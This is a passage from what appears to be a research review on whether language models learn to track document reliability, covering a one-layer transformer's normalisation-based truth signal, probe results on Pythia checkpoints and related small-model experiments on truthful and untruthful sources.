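Careless writing probably provides the weakest signal. Blogs and comment sections contain misremembered dates and mistyped numbers, and most such errors follow no pattern, although careless writers also repeat popular misconceptions. Nearly everything else on the page may be true. Suppose that half of all writers are careful and get 2 per cent of their claims wrong, while the other half are careless and get 4 per cent wrong. One error raises the probability that the writer is careless from 50 to 67 per cent, but the chance that the next claim is wrong rises only from 3 to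 3.3 per cent. Misspellings might help to identify careless writers, but not fluent ones who never check facts. Liu and colleagues treat spelling and grammar mistakes as warning signs of an unreliable source, but this is an assumption behind their labels, not a finding.

### How to test for clustering directly

A decisive study would sample documents from a pretraining corpus, extract the factual claims in each and check them against outside evidence. The researchers would judge each claim by what the document asserts, so correctly saying that an event did not happen would count as true, and a confident invention would count as false. They would count a repeated claim only once, because a page that repeats one falsehood ten times does not show that different falsehoods occur together.

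Researchers could compare pairs of claims from the same document with pairs from different documents that share a topic and format. The classification by Wettig and colleagues would suit this because topic and format are nearly independent in it, so most combinations should occur often enough to compare. If claims from the same document were no more alike in accuracy than claims from matched documents, topic and format would explain the clustering.

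To separate facts from finer differences of style, the researchers could also train two models to predict whether a claim is true. The first would see the rest of the document with names, numbers and other factual details hidden. The second would see the same text plus the verdicts on the document's other claims. The difference in their prediction losses, in bits per claim, would measure how much the verdicts add to what style already predicts. A difference near zero would be compatible with the persona hypothesis but would remove the incentive that the co-occurrence hypothesis relies on.

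The main obstacle is the inaccuracy of automatic checking. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports that two checkers, MiniCheck and GPT-4o, agreed with human labels on 83 and 84 per cent of claims in biographies. Suppose that 5 per cent of the claims in a corpus are false and a checker misjudges 16 per cent of both true and false claims. It would flag 19 per cent of all claims as false, and nearly four in five of those would be true. Even if its mistakes were random, they would reduce the measured correlation between claims to about a seventh of its real value.

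Newer models with web search should make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes are unlikely to be random. The same paper notes that the checker tended to reject true claims that were vague or required extra reasoning. Some documents contain many such claims, so the checker's mistakes would cluster by document and could look like clustered falsehoods. People would therefore need to check some claims by hand, without seeing the pages they came from, because a page's appearance could influence their verdicts.

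## How a one-layer model learns to detect a false document

A model could lower its loss by inferring whether a document is true, but training might never lead it to do so. Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether it does by training very small transformers on the two-claim documents for which they had calculated the reduction in loss. The models learned to separate true documents from false ones, and the simplest is small enough to explain weight by weight.

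### The task and the model

Each document has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute, such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". As in the earlier calculation, both attributes are correct with probability ρ and otherwise both are random. The model should give "Tokyo" a lower probability after "France, Rome, Japan" than after "France, Paris, Japan", but the only evidence that "Rome" is wrong is that the training documents usually pair France with Paris.

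For the mathematical analysis, Ravfogel and colleagues used a stripped-down transformer. With 20 subjects and 20 attributes, it represents each token by a vector of 83 numbers. Forty input entries record which token is present, three entries record its position, and forty output entries hold the scores of the candidates for the next token. The model makes a prediction in three steps:

1. **Attention.** It multiplies the vector of every token so far by a matrix W, averages the results and adds the average to the current token's vector.
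2. **Normalisation.** It divides the new vector by its length, so that every vector ends up with length 1.
3. **Prediction.** It multiplies the output entries by a constant, about 9.1, and converts them into probabilities. Higher scores get more probability.

The model gives every earlier token the same fixed attention weight, whereas an ordinary transformer learns how much weight to give each one. Training changes only W.

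### Why a true pair leaves a shorter vector

Let e(France) be a vector with a 1 in France's input entry and zeros elsewhere, and let u(Paris) be a vector with a 1 in the output entry for Paris. After training, W has roughly this effect:

W e(France) = −a₁ e(France) + b₁ u(Paris)

W e(Paris) = a₂ e(France) − b₂ u(Paris)

All four coefficients are positive. When the model processes a subject, W recalls the expected attribute and subtracts the subject. When it processes an attribute, W subtracts that attribute and adds the subject it belongs to. If all the coefficients equal 1, the two lines add up to zero, so a true pair leaves nothing behind. For the false pair "France, Rome", four terms remain:

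−e(France) + e(Italy) + u(Paris) − u(Rome)

The model can detect this difference through the length of the vector. At the attribute's position, the vector also contains the attribute's own input entry and an entry for position 2, each equal to 1. For a true pair these are the only entries, so the squared length is 1 + 1 = 2. For a false pair the four remaining terms are also present. Each has size ½, because attention averages over two tokens, so the squared length is 2 + 4 × ¼ = 3. (These sums leave out some terms in W that depend only on position and are the same in every document.)

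Before normalisation, the entry for position 2 equals 1 whether the pair is true or false. Normalisation divides it by the vector's length, giving 1/√2 (about 0.71) after a true pair and 1/√3 (about 0.58) after a false one. A linear probe could classify every pair correctly from this entry alone, using a threshold of 0.64.

### What the theorems prove

The theorem on linear separation states that this model's truth signal requires normalisation. Without it, no linear probe at the attribute's position can separate all true pairs from all false ones. For example, France–Paris and Italy–Rome are true pairs, while France–Rome and Italy–Paris are false. Before normalisation, the vector for a pair is the sum of a part that depends on the subject and a part that depends on the attribute. The two true vectors therefore add up to the same total as the two false ones, because each total includes both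 countries and both cities once. A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of a vector's entries, so its scores for the true pairs also add up to the same total as its scores for the false pairs. The probe therefore cannot score both true pairs above a threshold and both false pairs below it.

Dividing each vector by its length removes this obstacle because the false vectors are longer. The theorem shows that a linear probe then exists as long as a₁a₂ + b₁b₂ is not zero, which holds whenever the coefficients are positive.

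A second theorem, on sharpening, concerns the prediction of the last token. After "France, Paris, Japan", Tokyo scores higher than every other token by a definite margin. After "France, Rome, Japan", the margin is exactly zero, because Tokyo ties with Paris. The model recalled Paris when it processed France, and "Rome" did not cancel it. Normalisation also shrinks all the scores after a false pair, but the tie would occur without it.

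With coefficients of 1, Tokyo's score shrinks only slightly, from 0.27 after a true pair to 0.24 after a false one. Larger coefficients make the difference substantial. If all four are 3, the squared length at "Japan" is 2 after a true pair and 6 after a false one, and Tokyo's score falls from 0.71 to 0.41. In the model with 20 subjects, this lowers the probability of Tokyo from 94 per cent to about 35 per cent, and Paris also gets about 35 per cent.

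Flattening the prediction after a false pair is better than ignoring the error, but the result is far from ideal. Each of the 20 attributes is then equally likely, so the best prediction gives each one 5 per cent, which is a surprise of 4.3 bits. If the model stayed as confident as after a true pair, most of the other attributes would have a surprise of 9.4 bits. The flatter prediction reduces this to 6.9 bits. The sharpening theorem proves only that the model becomes less decisive after a false pair, not that its probabilities are correct.

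Ravfogel and colleagues connect the result with work by Stolfo and colleagues (2024) on neurons that regulate confidence in pretrained language models. Those models also use normalisation to adjust their confidence.

### How training builds the detector

A third theorem shows how training can produce W. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In a version of the model without position entries, three large steps of gradient descent produce W, up to small errors. The first two steps use the loss on the first attribute, and the third uses the loss on the second attribute.

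The first step teaches W to recall Paris from France. The vector for France then contains both e(France) and u(Paris). Because normalisation fixes the vector's total length, the e(France) component limits how large the u(Paris) component can be, so the next step teaches W to subtract e(France).

In the last step, the model has to predict Tokyo after "France, Paris, Japan". The terms left over from France, −e(France) and u(Paris), take up room that could go to Tokyo. In a true document Paris always follows France, so W learns to use the token "Paris" to cancel those terms. In a false document, where "Rome" follows "France", the token "Rome" adds terms that would cancel the leftovers from Italy. Since there are none to cancel, the added terms remain alongside those left over from France. The model can then detect a false document by these uncancelled terms.

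False documents contribute almost nothing to any step of this proof. The same W forms even if ρ is 1 and every training document is true. Ravfogel and colleagues confirmed this in simulations, where a model trained only on true documents still distinguished them from false ones. In this simplified setting, the detector is a by-product of learning to recall facts under normalisation, and the benefit of tracking reliability plays no part in creating it.

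### Training the whole model

The simplified model may detect falsehoods only because its fixed attention always includes the first pair. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore also trained models in which the attention and the token vectors could change. In their main experiments, the model had one attention layer and vectors of 256 numbers, and the documents drew on 512 subjects and 512 attributes, with ρ set to 0.99. They trained it on 50,000 batches of 128 documents. As it trained, they fitted linear probes to tell true documents from false ones, using equal numbers of each.

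The model learned in two phases. Within about 1,000 batches, it had memorised the facts and predicted the correct attribute in more than 99 per cent of true documents. It gave the correct attribute just as high a probability in false documents, where the answer was random. The truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, and at roughly the same time the model began to lower that probability in false documents. By then it had trained on about 960,000 documents, about 9,600 of them false.

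Ravfogel and colleagues scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The final AUC was 0.91 at the second subject, where the model predicts the second attribute, but only 0.57 at the first attribute. With trainable attention, the model can compare France with Rome when it reaches "Japan", and doing so earlier is unnecessary. A probe at the wrong position could therefore miss a signal that the model uses.

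The signal also depended on the model's size. With vectors of 32 numbers, the probe at the second subject did no better than chance. With vectors of 64 numbers, its AUC was 0.92 for 512 subjects but only 0.75 for 4,096, which suggests that the truth signal is weaker when the model has little capacity beyond what it needs to store its facts.

The mechanism resembled the theoretical one but was not identical. The model learned token vectors in which a subject and its correct attribute pointed in roughly opposite directions along the main axis of variation. Averaging the vectors of a true pair therefore cancelled much of them, without a separate step to recall the attribute. As in the theory, a probe failed before normalisation and succeeded after it. When the researchers froze the token vectors at random values and trained the rest of a model with only 32 subjects, the pattern was much closer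 to the theoretical W.

Three-layer models learned a different solution in four of five runs. One layer gathered information about the first pair at the attribute's position, and the next layer copied the resulting truth signal to the second subject's position.

### How many false documents are needed

Ravfogel and colleagues tried values of ρ from 0.5 to 1. The truth signal took longer to appear when false documents were rarer, but it still appeared at ρ = 0.999, when only one document in a thousand was false. A small model with little else to learn can evidently learn a signal that reduces its average loss by only about 0.011 bits. A large model has many other regularities to learn, so the result does not show that it would do the same.

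At ρ = 1, the simplified model developed the signal but the fully trained one did not. When every document is true, the first pair doesn't help predict the second attribute, and it even interferes because the recalled "Paris" competes with "Tokyo". Ravfogel and colleagues show in a further calculation that training then shifts attention towards the current token. The model therefore loses access to the first pair and cannot detect an error there.

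The two results at ρ = 1 suggest that recall under normalisation can produce the cancellation by itself, but that a model that can ignore earlier claims may need some false documents to make those claims worth checking. The reduction in prediction loss would explain why even a few false documents are enough. This is a conjecture, because the attention calculation covers only true documents, and Ravfogel and colleagues have no theory of how the timing depends on ρ.

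The experiment shows that a small transformer can form a linear truth signal using only the facts it has memorised, without any cues from style.

### The same use of normalisation in another task

In a separate line of work, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) found a similar role for vector length. For *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, they trained 45 models of about 4,000 parameters each on shuffled groups of three tokens. One token in each group, the parent, has one of two values with equal probability. The other two, its children, each match the parent's value with a probability of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the context. If that probability is 0.8, the parent has an 80 per cent chance of matching a single observed child and a 94 per cent chance of matching two children that agree.

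After attention, one component of the model's vector showed which value the evidence favoured, but it was no larger after two agreeing children than after one. Because the rest of the vector shrank when the second child appeared, normalisation enlarged this component, and the model became more confident. Adding to the component by hand changed the predictions for the parent and the unseen child together, in close to the proportions that Bayes' rule requires.

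In the truth experiment, the shorter vector reflects the match between a claim and a memorised fact, while in Mohammadpour and Franke's models it reflects how many tokens have been seen. But both kinds of model use normalisation to turn length into confidence. Mohammadpour and Franke also addressed the problem of combining several pieces of evidence, which doesn't arise in the four-token documents because the model has only one earlier claim to check.

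The models could combine evidence in a new context, but imperfectly. The researchers removed from training the cases in which the parent followed both children in one context, then tested the models on those cases. The vector shrank only 67 per cent as much as in familiar contexts, which left the models underconfident.

### Sentences about real facts

To move closer to ordinary language, Ravfogel and colleagues used CounterFact, a collection of simple factual statements about, for example, where people were born and which languages they speak. They made false versions by replacing the correct attribute with another from the same relation, such as one language with another. They then joined the statements in pairs, with both true in 99 per cent of pairs and both false in the rest. The models had two, five or nine layers and, unlike the earlier ones, included feed-forward blocks, which process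 each token separately and make up much of an ordinary transformer.

As before, the models memorised the facts, then developed a linear truth signal, and then became less certain after a false statement. For statements about where people work, a probe on the final layer separated true from false almost perfectly by the end of training. The models memorised facts at about the same rate in every run, but differed in how quickly they lowered the probability of the memorised answer after a falsehood. In a one-layer version, the probe's accuracy rose early, dipped and then rose again, so a single measurement during training could have been misleading.

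These results show that the effect does not depend on four-token documents or on the absence of feed-forward blocks. The sentences were real, but the link between them was still artificial, because the researchers followed every false statement with another false one and each model was trained on only one relation.

### Checkpoints of a large model

Ravfogel and colleagues tested Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters that the research group EleutherAI trained on ordinary text. EleutherAI saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, throughout training. The researchers gave each checkpoint sets of four CounterFact statements in which the first three were either all true or all false.

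They measured three things at the last statement. The memorisation rate is how often the model's most likely next token was the correct one. The entropy gap is how much more uncertain the model was after false statements than after true ones. The AUC is for a linear probe that tried to tell from the model's activations whether the preceding statements were true. A selection of the checkpoints shows the trend:

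| Training step | Memorisation rate | Entropy gap | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 0.242 | 0.219 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 0.547 | 0.286 | 0.67 |
| 20,000 | 0.655 | 0.355 | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 0.772 | 0.421 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.82 |
| 130,000 | 0.858 | 0.565 | 0.78 |
| 143,000 | 0.875 | 0.518 | 0.83 |

All three measures rose substantially. An untrained model should give an AUC of about 0.5, so the starting value of 0.38 suggests the probe measurements are noisy. The real improvement is probably from about 0.5 to 0.83. The drop at step 130,000 also looks like noise.

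The two phases are much less distinct in the large model than in the small ones. By step 3,000, the large model had memorised only a quarter of the test facts, but the entropy gap had already reached about two-fifths of its final size. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the phases overlap because new facts keep appearing throughout a large model's training, whereas all the facts appeared early in the small models' training. Still, the gap kept growing late in training, from 0.419 at step 80,000 to 0.518 at the end, while memorisation rose only from 82 to 88 per cent.

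The Pythia results show that a signal about the truth of earlier statements develops alongside factual knowledge in a model trained on ordinary text, but not that clustered falsehoods caused it. False statements are also surprising as text, and a general response to surprising text might produce both a readable signal and greater uncertainty. Ruling this out would require comparing false statements with true ones that are equally unexpected.

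The mechanism in Pythia also appears to differ from the one in the small model. Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation creates Pythia's truth signal, which built up gradually over many layers. They present their small model as one possible route to a truth signal, probably not the only one.

### Other routes in large models

Later studies of other models also suggest that truth signals develop over several layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* distinguishes a general direction, which works for both affirmative and negated statements, from one that gives reversed results on negated statements. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38 per cent of the truth-related variation and the general one for about 10 per cent. By the middle layers, the general direction had become the stronger. The one-layer model has no such progression because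 a single comparison produces the whole signal.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) examined which components produce a truth direction in 14 pretrained models. At the layer where the direction was easiest to read, attention contributed more to it than the feed-forward block did. One layer later, the feed-forward block worked against the direction. The importance of attention is weak support for the one-layer model, because attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, and almost any method of comparing a subject with its attribute would need it.

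A more direct test is to replace activations in a large model and see whether its response to an error changes. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) used this method to compare how models process correct and incorrect completions, but replacing the activations at a single layer gave a null result in both Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. If several layers share the work of checking a fact, changing one of them might have little effect. It is also possible that the researchers changed the wrong part of the computation.

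There are theoretical reasons why a linear direction might form without normalisation. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) derives exact equations for how directions that represent concepts develop as simple linear networks train. These directions are more consistent in networks with more layers. The analysis applies to concepts in general and does not identify how a model would compute truth, but it suggests that depth could partly replace normalisation, which helps the direction form in a one-layer model.

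### From one relation to many

A useful estimate of reliability has to carry over from one kind of fact to another. If a document gives the wrong capital for France, a model should also become less confident about the document's dates and birthplaces. The experiments on small models did not test this. The artificial documents contained only one relation, and in the CounterFact experiments the researchers trained a separate model for each relation. They left transfer between relations to future work.

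The mechanism could in principle transfer between relations. A false pair lengthens the vector whichever fact is wrong, so a false capital and a false birthplace would change the position entry in the same way. But the model would first have to recall the right attribute for each relation. Given the token "France", it might recall Paris, the euro or the French language, and only one of these should cancel the attribute in the document.

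Four of the five researchers have since studied that part of the problem. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained small models on facts from many relations. Each subject's vector came to resemble a sum of the vectors for all its attributes, and a feed-forward block selected the attribute needed to answer the question. The block had learned a general method of selection, since it still selected the right attributes without further training when the researchers gave the subjects new vectors for a different set of facts.

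This shows how a model could retrieve the right fact to check a claim against. But the training data contained no false documents, so the study does not show whether a model would use that fact to judge a source. A direct test would train one model on several relations that share a truth bit, but leave out documents that combine two of them, such as capitals and birthplaces. If a false capital then made the model less confident about a birthplace, the model would have learned an estimate of reliability that applies beyond the combinations in its training data.

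In large models, truth directions seem to transfer only partly. Vicidomini tested the open model Qwen2.5-1.5B on CounterFact statements. A single truth direction reached an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.85 for a probe that could use all the activations. When the test mixed CounterFact with TruthfulQA, the single direction fell to 0.64, but the full probe still reached 0.84. The activations still contained the information, but one direction could not capture it for both datasets.

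*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that large models contain both general truth directions and directions specific to one domain. Steering along the domain-specific directions made models more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while steering along the general one made performance slightly worse. In the one-layer model, the same change in vector length both reveals a false document and lowers the model's confidence in the next claim. A general truth direction in a large model may be readable without having a similar effect on its output.

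## Small models trained on reliable and unreliable sources

Ravfogel and colleagues trained their one-layer model on documents that had no named authors and contained random false claims. Joshi and colleagues instead attached a named source to every statement in their training data and varied which sources were wrong, and about what. Krestnikov left sources out and varied how predictable the wrong answers were.

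### Agents that are right about everything or about different things

Joshi and colleagues trained small transformers on equations, each of which began with a token naming the agent that produced it. Every operator had a true and a false reading. For example, the true reading of one operator adds the last digit of x to the last digit of 2y, while its false reading adds the first digit of 2x to the last digit of y. If x = 27 and y = 14, the true answer is 15 and the false one is 9. A truthful agent used the true reading at least 80 per cent of the time, and an untruthful agent at most 20 per cent.

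One experiment had four agents and between 8 and 20 operators. In one version of the data, two agents were truthful on every operator and the other two on none. In the other version, each agent was truthful on a different set of operators, so no agent was reliable overall. After training a model on each version, the researchers fitted a linear probe to its activations at the equals sign, just before the answer, to predict whether the answer would be true. They fitted the probe on half the operators and tested it on the rest. The probe scored higher on the first version, whatever the number of operators, and its scores varied more from run to run on the second.

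The design makes this result almost inevitable. The same four agents appear with both halves of the operators, so a probe could succeed by detecting the tokens for the two truthful agents, even if the model neither grouped those agents together nor represented truthfulness.

A more demanding test held out one of four operators for some agents. Agents A, B and C appeared with all four operators, while D, E, F and G appeared with only three. D was untruthful on all three, G was truthful on all three, and E and F were mixed. The researchers tested the model on the answers these four agents would give with the fourth operator. When A and B were always truthful and C was always untruthful, the model favoured the true answer for G and the false answer for D. It could do this only by connecting G with A and B, and D with C, through their behaviour on the other operators.

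When A, B and C were each truthful on just two operators, there was no clear pattern, and the model mostly gave false answers for G, the most truthful agent. Joshi and colleagues explain that the agent most similar to G in the training data was untruthful on the held-out operator. The model may therefore have been predicting, in both versions, that an agent will answer as similar agents do. This gives true answers for a truthful agent only if the agents it resembles are also truthful on the held-out operator.

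The labels "true" and "false" don't affect this process, because swapping them for every operator would have left the equations unchanged. The model learned that there were two groups, much as the network Andreas trained learned to distinguish A-type from B-type authors. To treat one group as correct, a model would need more information, such as outside facts that only one group gets right.

### Both answers are present before the model gives one

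Joshi and colleagues also tested whether the model works out only the answer it is going to give. They took the model trained with consistently truthful and untruthful agents and fitted two probes to its last layer, one to predict the true answer and the other to predict the false answer. Each predicted the first digit where the two answers differed. They also trained control probes to predict the answer to an unrelated operation. The table gives the accuracy of all the probes on the held-out operator, in per cent.

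| Probe | D (least truthful) | E | F | G (most truthful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 93 | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Control for the true answer | 48 | 45 | 45 | 46 |
| False answer | 96 | 95 | 91 | 79 |
| Control for the false answer | 25 | 25 | 25 | 24 |

Even for G, the false answer was readable 79 per cent of the time, more than three times as often as its control.

Joshi and colleagues suggest that the model calculates both answers so that it can pick the one that suits the agent. A simpler explanation is that no agent in the data was perfectly consistent. If G uses the false reading 10 per cent of the time, a model that minimises its loss must give the false answer a probability of 10 per cent, which requires calculating that answer. A model trained on perfectly consistent agents might calculate only one answer. Probes also cannot show how the model chooses between the answers. Testing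 that would require changing the activations that represent the agent and checking whether the output switches.

The largest gap between this experiment and the reliability hypothesis is that the agent token identifies the source, so the model has to learn what each agent is like but never has to infer from the text which agent is writing. Andreas's network did have to infer its authors. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and two others: they made the true and false readings equally hard to calculate, and their truthful agents agreed on nearly everything.

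### Why comparing pairs of answers misleads

The problems in Krestnikov's main corpus did not indicate whether the correct or the wrong solution would follow. Comparing the probability a model gives the correct solution with the probability it gives the wrong one is an unfair test of its preference when errors are random.

Suppose that a generator can produce ten wrong solutions to a problem, all equally likely. A model that reproduces the frequencies in its training data will give the correct solution a probability of 50 per cent and each wrong solution 5 per cent. The model would produce a wrong solution half the time, even though the correct solution is ten times as likely as any single wrong one and has 91 per cent of the pair's combined probability.

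Krestnikov's summed share avoids this by counting every possible wrong solution:

summed share = p(correct) / [p(correct) + p(wrong₁) + … + p(wrongₙ)]

The model in the example scores exactly 50 per cent on this measure, however many wrong solutions there are.

With random errors, the model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct solution in 87.4 per cent of pairs. It gave the correct solution 77.6 per cent of the combined probability when compared with the one wrong solution in the corpus, but the correct solution's summed share was only 59.0 per cent. The correction therefore reduces the apparent preference, measured as the excess over 50 per cent, from 37 or 28 percentage points to 9. In a separate corpus, where each problem appeared with either a correct or a wrong solution, the summed share at this model size was 59.4 per cent.

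The measure has a weakness, because a model that cannot do the mathematics spreads probability over many wrong solutions and scores below 50 per cent. In the main corpus, the model with 3.5 million parameters scored 19 per cent. This does not mean that it preferred errors, since in a related test a model of the same size gave the correct solution a probability of only 64 per cent even though its training data contained no errors. At 86 million parameters the corresponding figure was 99.7 per cent, so the main corpus result at that size is much easier to interpret.

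The summed share also requires a complete list of possible errors, which rarely exists for ordinary text. Krestnikov tried it on Wikipedia paragraphs in which about 2,800 other names could replace the right one. An 86-million-parameter model trained on unaltered text gave the right name 5.6 per cent of the total, too little to show any preference.

### When errors follow a rule

In another version of the corpus, every wrong solution of a given type followed one false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c. The correct solution's share at 86 million parameters was then about 49 per cent, and 50.1 per cent in the separate corpus.

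A single false rule allows only one wrong solution per problem, so comparing it with the correct solution is a fair test, and the more frequent solution in training won. When 60 per cent of the training solutions followed the false rule, a model with 3.5 million parameters preferred the false solution in 72 per cent of pairs, rising to 90 per cent of pairs when 80 per cent did. Frequency did not have the same effect when the errors were random. With four random errors for every correct solution, the larger model still gave the correct solution 36 per cent of the probability, compared with the 20 per cent it would give by matching the frequencies.

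The result for consistent errors also held for real sentences. When Krestnikov replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs using one fixed scheme, models preferred the original paragraph in only 46 to 49 per cent of pairs. The one exception was a false rule built in a different way, where models with 86 million parameters preferred the correct answer 55.6 per cent of the time. It is therefore still unclear which properties of a false rule matter.

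To separate the predictability of the errors from their form, Krestnikov trained larger models on multiplication problems whose wrong answers came from a fixed family, and varied how the wrong answer to each problem was selected. The table gives the summed share of the correct answer, in per cent, and includes models trained on a single false rule for comparison. A dash means there was no run.

| How the wrong answer was selected | 418M | 474M | 1.12B | 2.16B | 3.08B |
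|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 54.5 | 56.6 |
| By a formula the models never learned | 56.1 | 54.8 | – | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| By one false rule | 50.2 | 49.9 | 49.5 | 50.7 | 49.3 |
| By one visible digit of the problem | 44.7 | 43.4 | 43.8 | 43.1 | 43.7 |

The formula in the second row used all the numbers in the problem and completely determined the wrong answer. The models never learned it, and the results were about the same as for random errors. A pattern in the errors therefore matters only if a model can learn it.

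The shares in the bottom row are harder to explain because the correct answer fell below half. A model that had fully learned which wrong answer to expect should divide the probability evenly between that answer and the correct one, as happened with the single false rule. At 474 million parameters, the published ratios imply that the correct answer held roughly 43 per cent, the wrong answer selected by the digit about 24 per cent, and all the other wrong answers about 33 per cent. The model had learned the pattern only partly, and much of the probability lost by the correct answer went to answers that the corpus would not have used for that problem. This looks more like confusion than the adoption of a false system, but the saved results are not enough to tell which it was.

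The preference for correct answers over random errors may also depend on the type of model. The models in the table use a recent design, Qwen3. A model of similar size with the older GPT-2 design gave the correct answer only 51.2 per cent of the time against random errors, barely more than frequency alone would produce.

### The claims that Krestnikov withdrew

In the revised version of the paper, Krestnikov withdrew the claim that a model prefers the truth more strongly when the false system needs a longer description.

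One experiment mixed several false rules and assigned them to problems at random. As the number of rules rose from two to ten, the proportion of pairs in which the correct solution beat a wrong one rose from 79 to 90 per cent, but the correct solution's summed share fell from 48 to 39 per cent. Adding rules divided the same false probability among more answers, so the correct solution could more easily beat each one. The other experiment used false rules that required the model to store increasing numbers of constants. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share against the single wrong answer in the corpus rose from 56 to 72 per cent, while its summed share fell from 56 to 51 per cent.

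Krestnikov withdrew two other claims. The first was that correct solutions do worse than chance against a consistent false rule. The false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter text tends to get a higher total probability. The second was that models of every size prefer correct solutions to random errors.

### Many experts with different mistakes

Even a modest preference in probability can make a large difference to what a model writes. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) showed this with simulated experts who wrote about a network of invented people and places. In one experiment, each expert had the right answer for a set fraction of the facts and an independently chosen wrong answer for the rest. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the experts' writing.

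With 100 experts who were each right about only 20 per cent of the facts, the model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. When it chose answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. The model gave the correct answer a low probability, but still a higher one than any wrong answer, because the experts made different mistakes. The same effect inflates Krestnikov's pairwise scores.

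This does not work if most experts make the same mistake. Abreu and colleagues suggest that a model can learn the right answers even then if people write mostly about what they know. They divided the facts into 5,000 subject areas and gave experts different specialities, so that each expert knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts. The model's accuracy was nearly perfect when there were enough experts and they rarely wrote outside their specialities. It fell as experts wrote more about subjects they did not know.

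No expert in this experiment was reliable on every subject, much like the agents of Joshi and colleagues that were truthful on different operators. But those agents used every operator equally often, whereas the experts mostly kept to their own fields. Correct statements were therefore the most common ones on each subject. A model could learn them from frequency alone, so knowing facts in many fields is not by itself evidence that it tracks its sources' reliability.

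### Conspiracy theories and careless errors

None of these experiments used real misinformation, so applying their results to it requires inference. Joshi and colleagues' experiments with agents show what a model can do when it can tell which source produced a statement. Krestnikov's experiments with contradictory problems show what happens when it can't, and how much the outcome then depends on whether the falsehoods are predictable.

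A coherent conspiracy theory resembles both an untruthful group of agents and a consistent false rule. On a page that clearly comes from the theory's supporters, a model should predict the theory's specific claims, even on a topic the site has never covered, provided that similar sites have. A question with no sign of its source is more like Krestnikov's problems, where a consistent falsehood competes with the truth on frequency. Counts by Jia and colleagues suggest that frequency would favour the falsehood for some claims, such as that fluoride causes cancer.

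Real conspiracy theories could be at a disadvantage compared with a false rule of algebra, because they conflict with facts that a model learns from other text. In one variation, Krestnikov added checks that tied problems solved by the false rule to other kinds of mathematics. The 86-million-parameter model then preferred the correct solution in 60.5 per cent of pairs, compared with 51.4 per cent without the checks. But there was no summed share for this experiment, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

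Careless errors are more like random ones. If twenty writers mistype a date in twenty different ways, the correct date is still the most common, and a model that gives its most probable answer will usually be right. Recognising a careless writer would only help the model lower its confidence. Popular misconceptions are an exception, because they are as predictable as the claims of a conspiracy theory.

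### Changing how strongly falsehoods cluster

The reliability hypothesis depends on falsehoods clustering by document. *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found, using invented biographies, that a model can also learn to distrust text when falsehoods are not clustered. Each training document described three people twice, in shuffled paragraphs, so a model could predict a repeated birthplace either from memory or by copying the earlier mention. The researchers tested the models with prompts that contradicted memorised biographies.

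Models trained on error-free documents followed the prompt even when it contradicted a fact they had memorised confidently. When the researchers altered 1 per cent of the details in the earlier mentions, models trained on the new data followed the prompt at first but came to favour their memory as training continued. Copying an earlier mention was now right only about 99 per cent of the time, so relying on memory worked better once it was more accurate than that.

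The errors were spread across all documents at the same rate, so no document was more reliable than another. The models learned to rely less on everything they read, with no need to judge the source. As a result, by the end of training they could use a biography in the prompt to answer only 31.5 per cent of questions about unfamiliar people. This figure rose to 84 per cent when some people appeared in the training data far more often than others. Models then relied on memory for the most common people and on the prompt for the rarest. A model that resists a false statement in its prompt may therefore do so because it is confident in the fact, without having judged the document unreliable.

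An experiment to isolate the effect of clustering would keep the number of false claims constant and change only how often they occur together. Ravfogel and colleagues varied the share of true documents, but not the correlation between the truth of the two claims in each document. If q is the share of claims that are false and c is that correlation, the second claim is false with probability q + c(1 − q) when the first is false. The table shows how much the first claim can reduce the loss on the second when 5 per cent of claims are false and there are many possible answers.

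| Correlation between claims | Chance of a second false claim after a first | Saving in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.286 |
| 0.5 | 52.5% | 0.076 |
| 0.1 | 14.5% | 0.005 |
| 0 | 5% | 0 |

Halving the correlation removes almost three-quarters of the saving, and at a correlation of 0.1 less than 2 per cent of it remains. Training the same small model at each level of correlation would show how much clustering is needed for a truth signal to form. If the signal still appeared at a correlation of zero, clustering could not be its cause, and it would more likely be a by-product of recalling facts.

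## What probes find inside large models

Researchers who trained small models on artificial data chose which sources were reliable. Large models learn from web text whose falsehoods nobody has catalogued, so the evidence has to come from their activations. But most truth probes test single claims rather than the reliability of the documents containing them.

### How to build and test a truth probe

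Researchers start with statements they know to be true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Berlin is the capital of France". They run each one through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually at the last token. The simplest method averages the vectors for the true statements and subtracts the average for the false ones. The result, w, is the truth direction. The score of a new vector h is

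score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages and ‖w‖ is the length of w. Logistic regression, the other common method, searches for the direction that best separates the labelled examples. Researchers then test the probe on statements it has not seen, preferably about other topics, and usually report the AUC.

AUC compares true statements with false ones, so it can miss a signal about the document. Suppose that a score has two parts:

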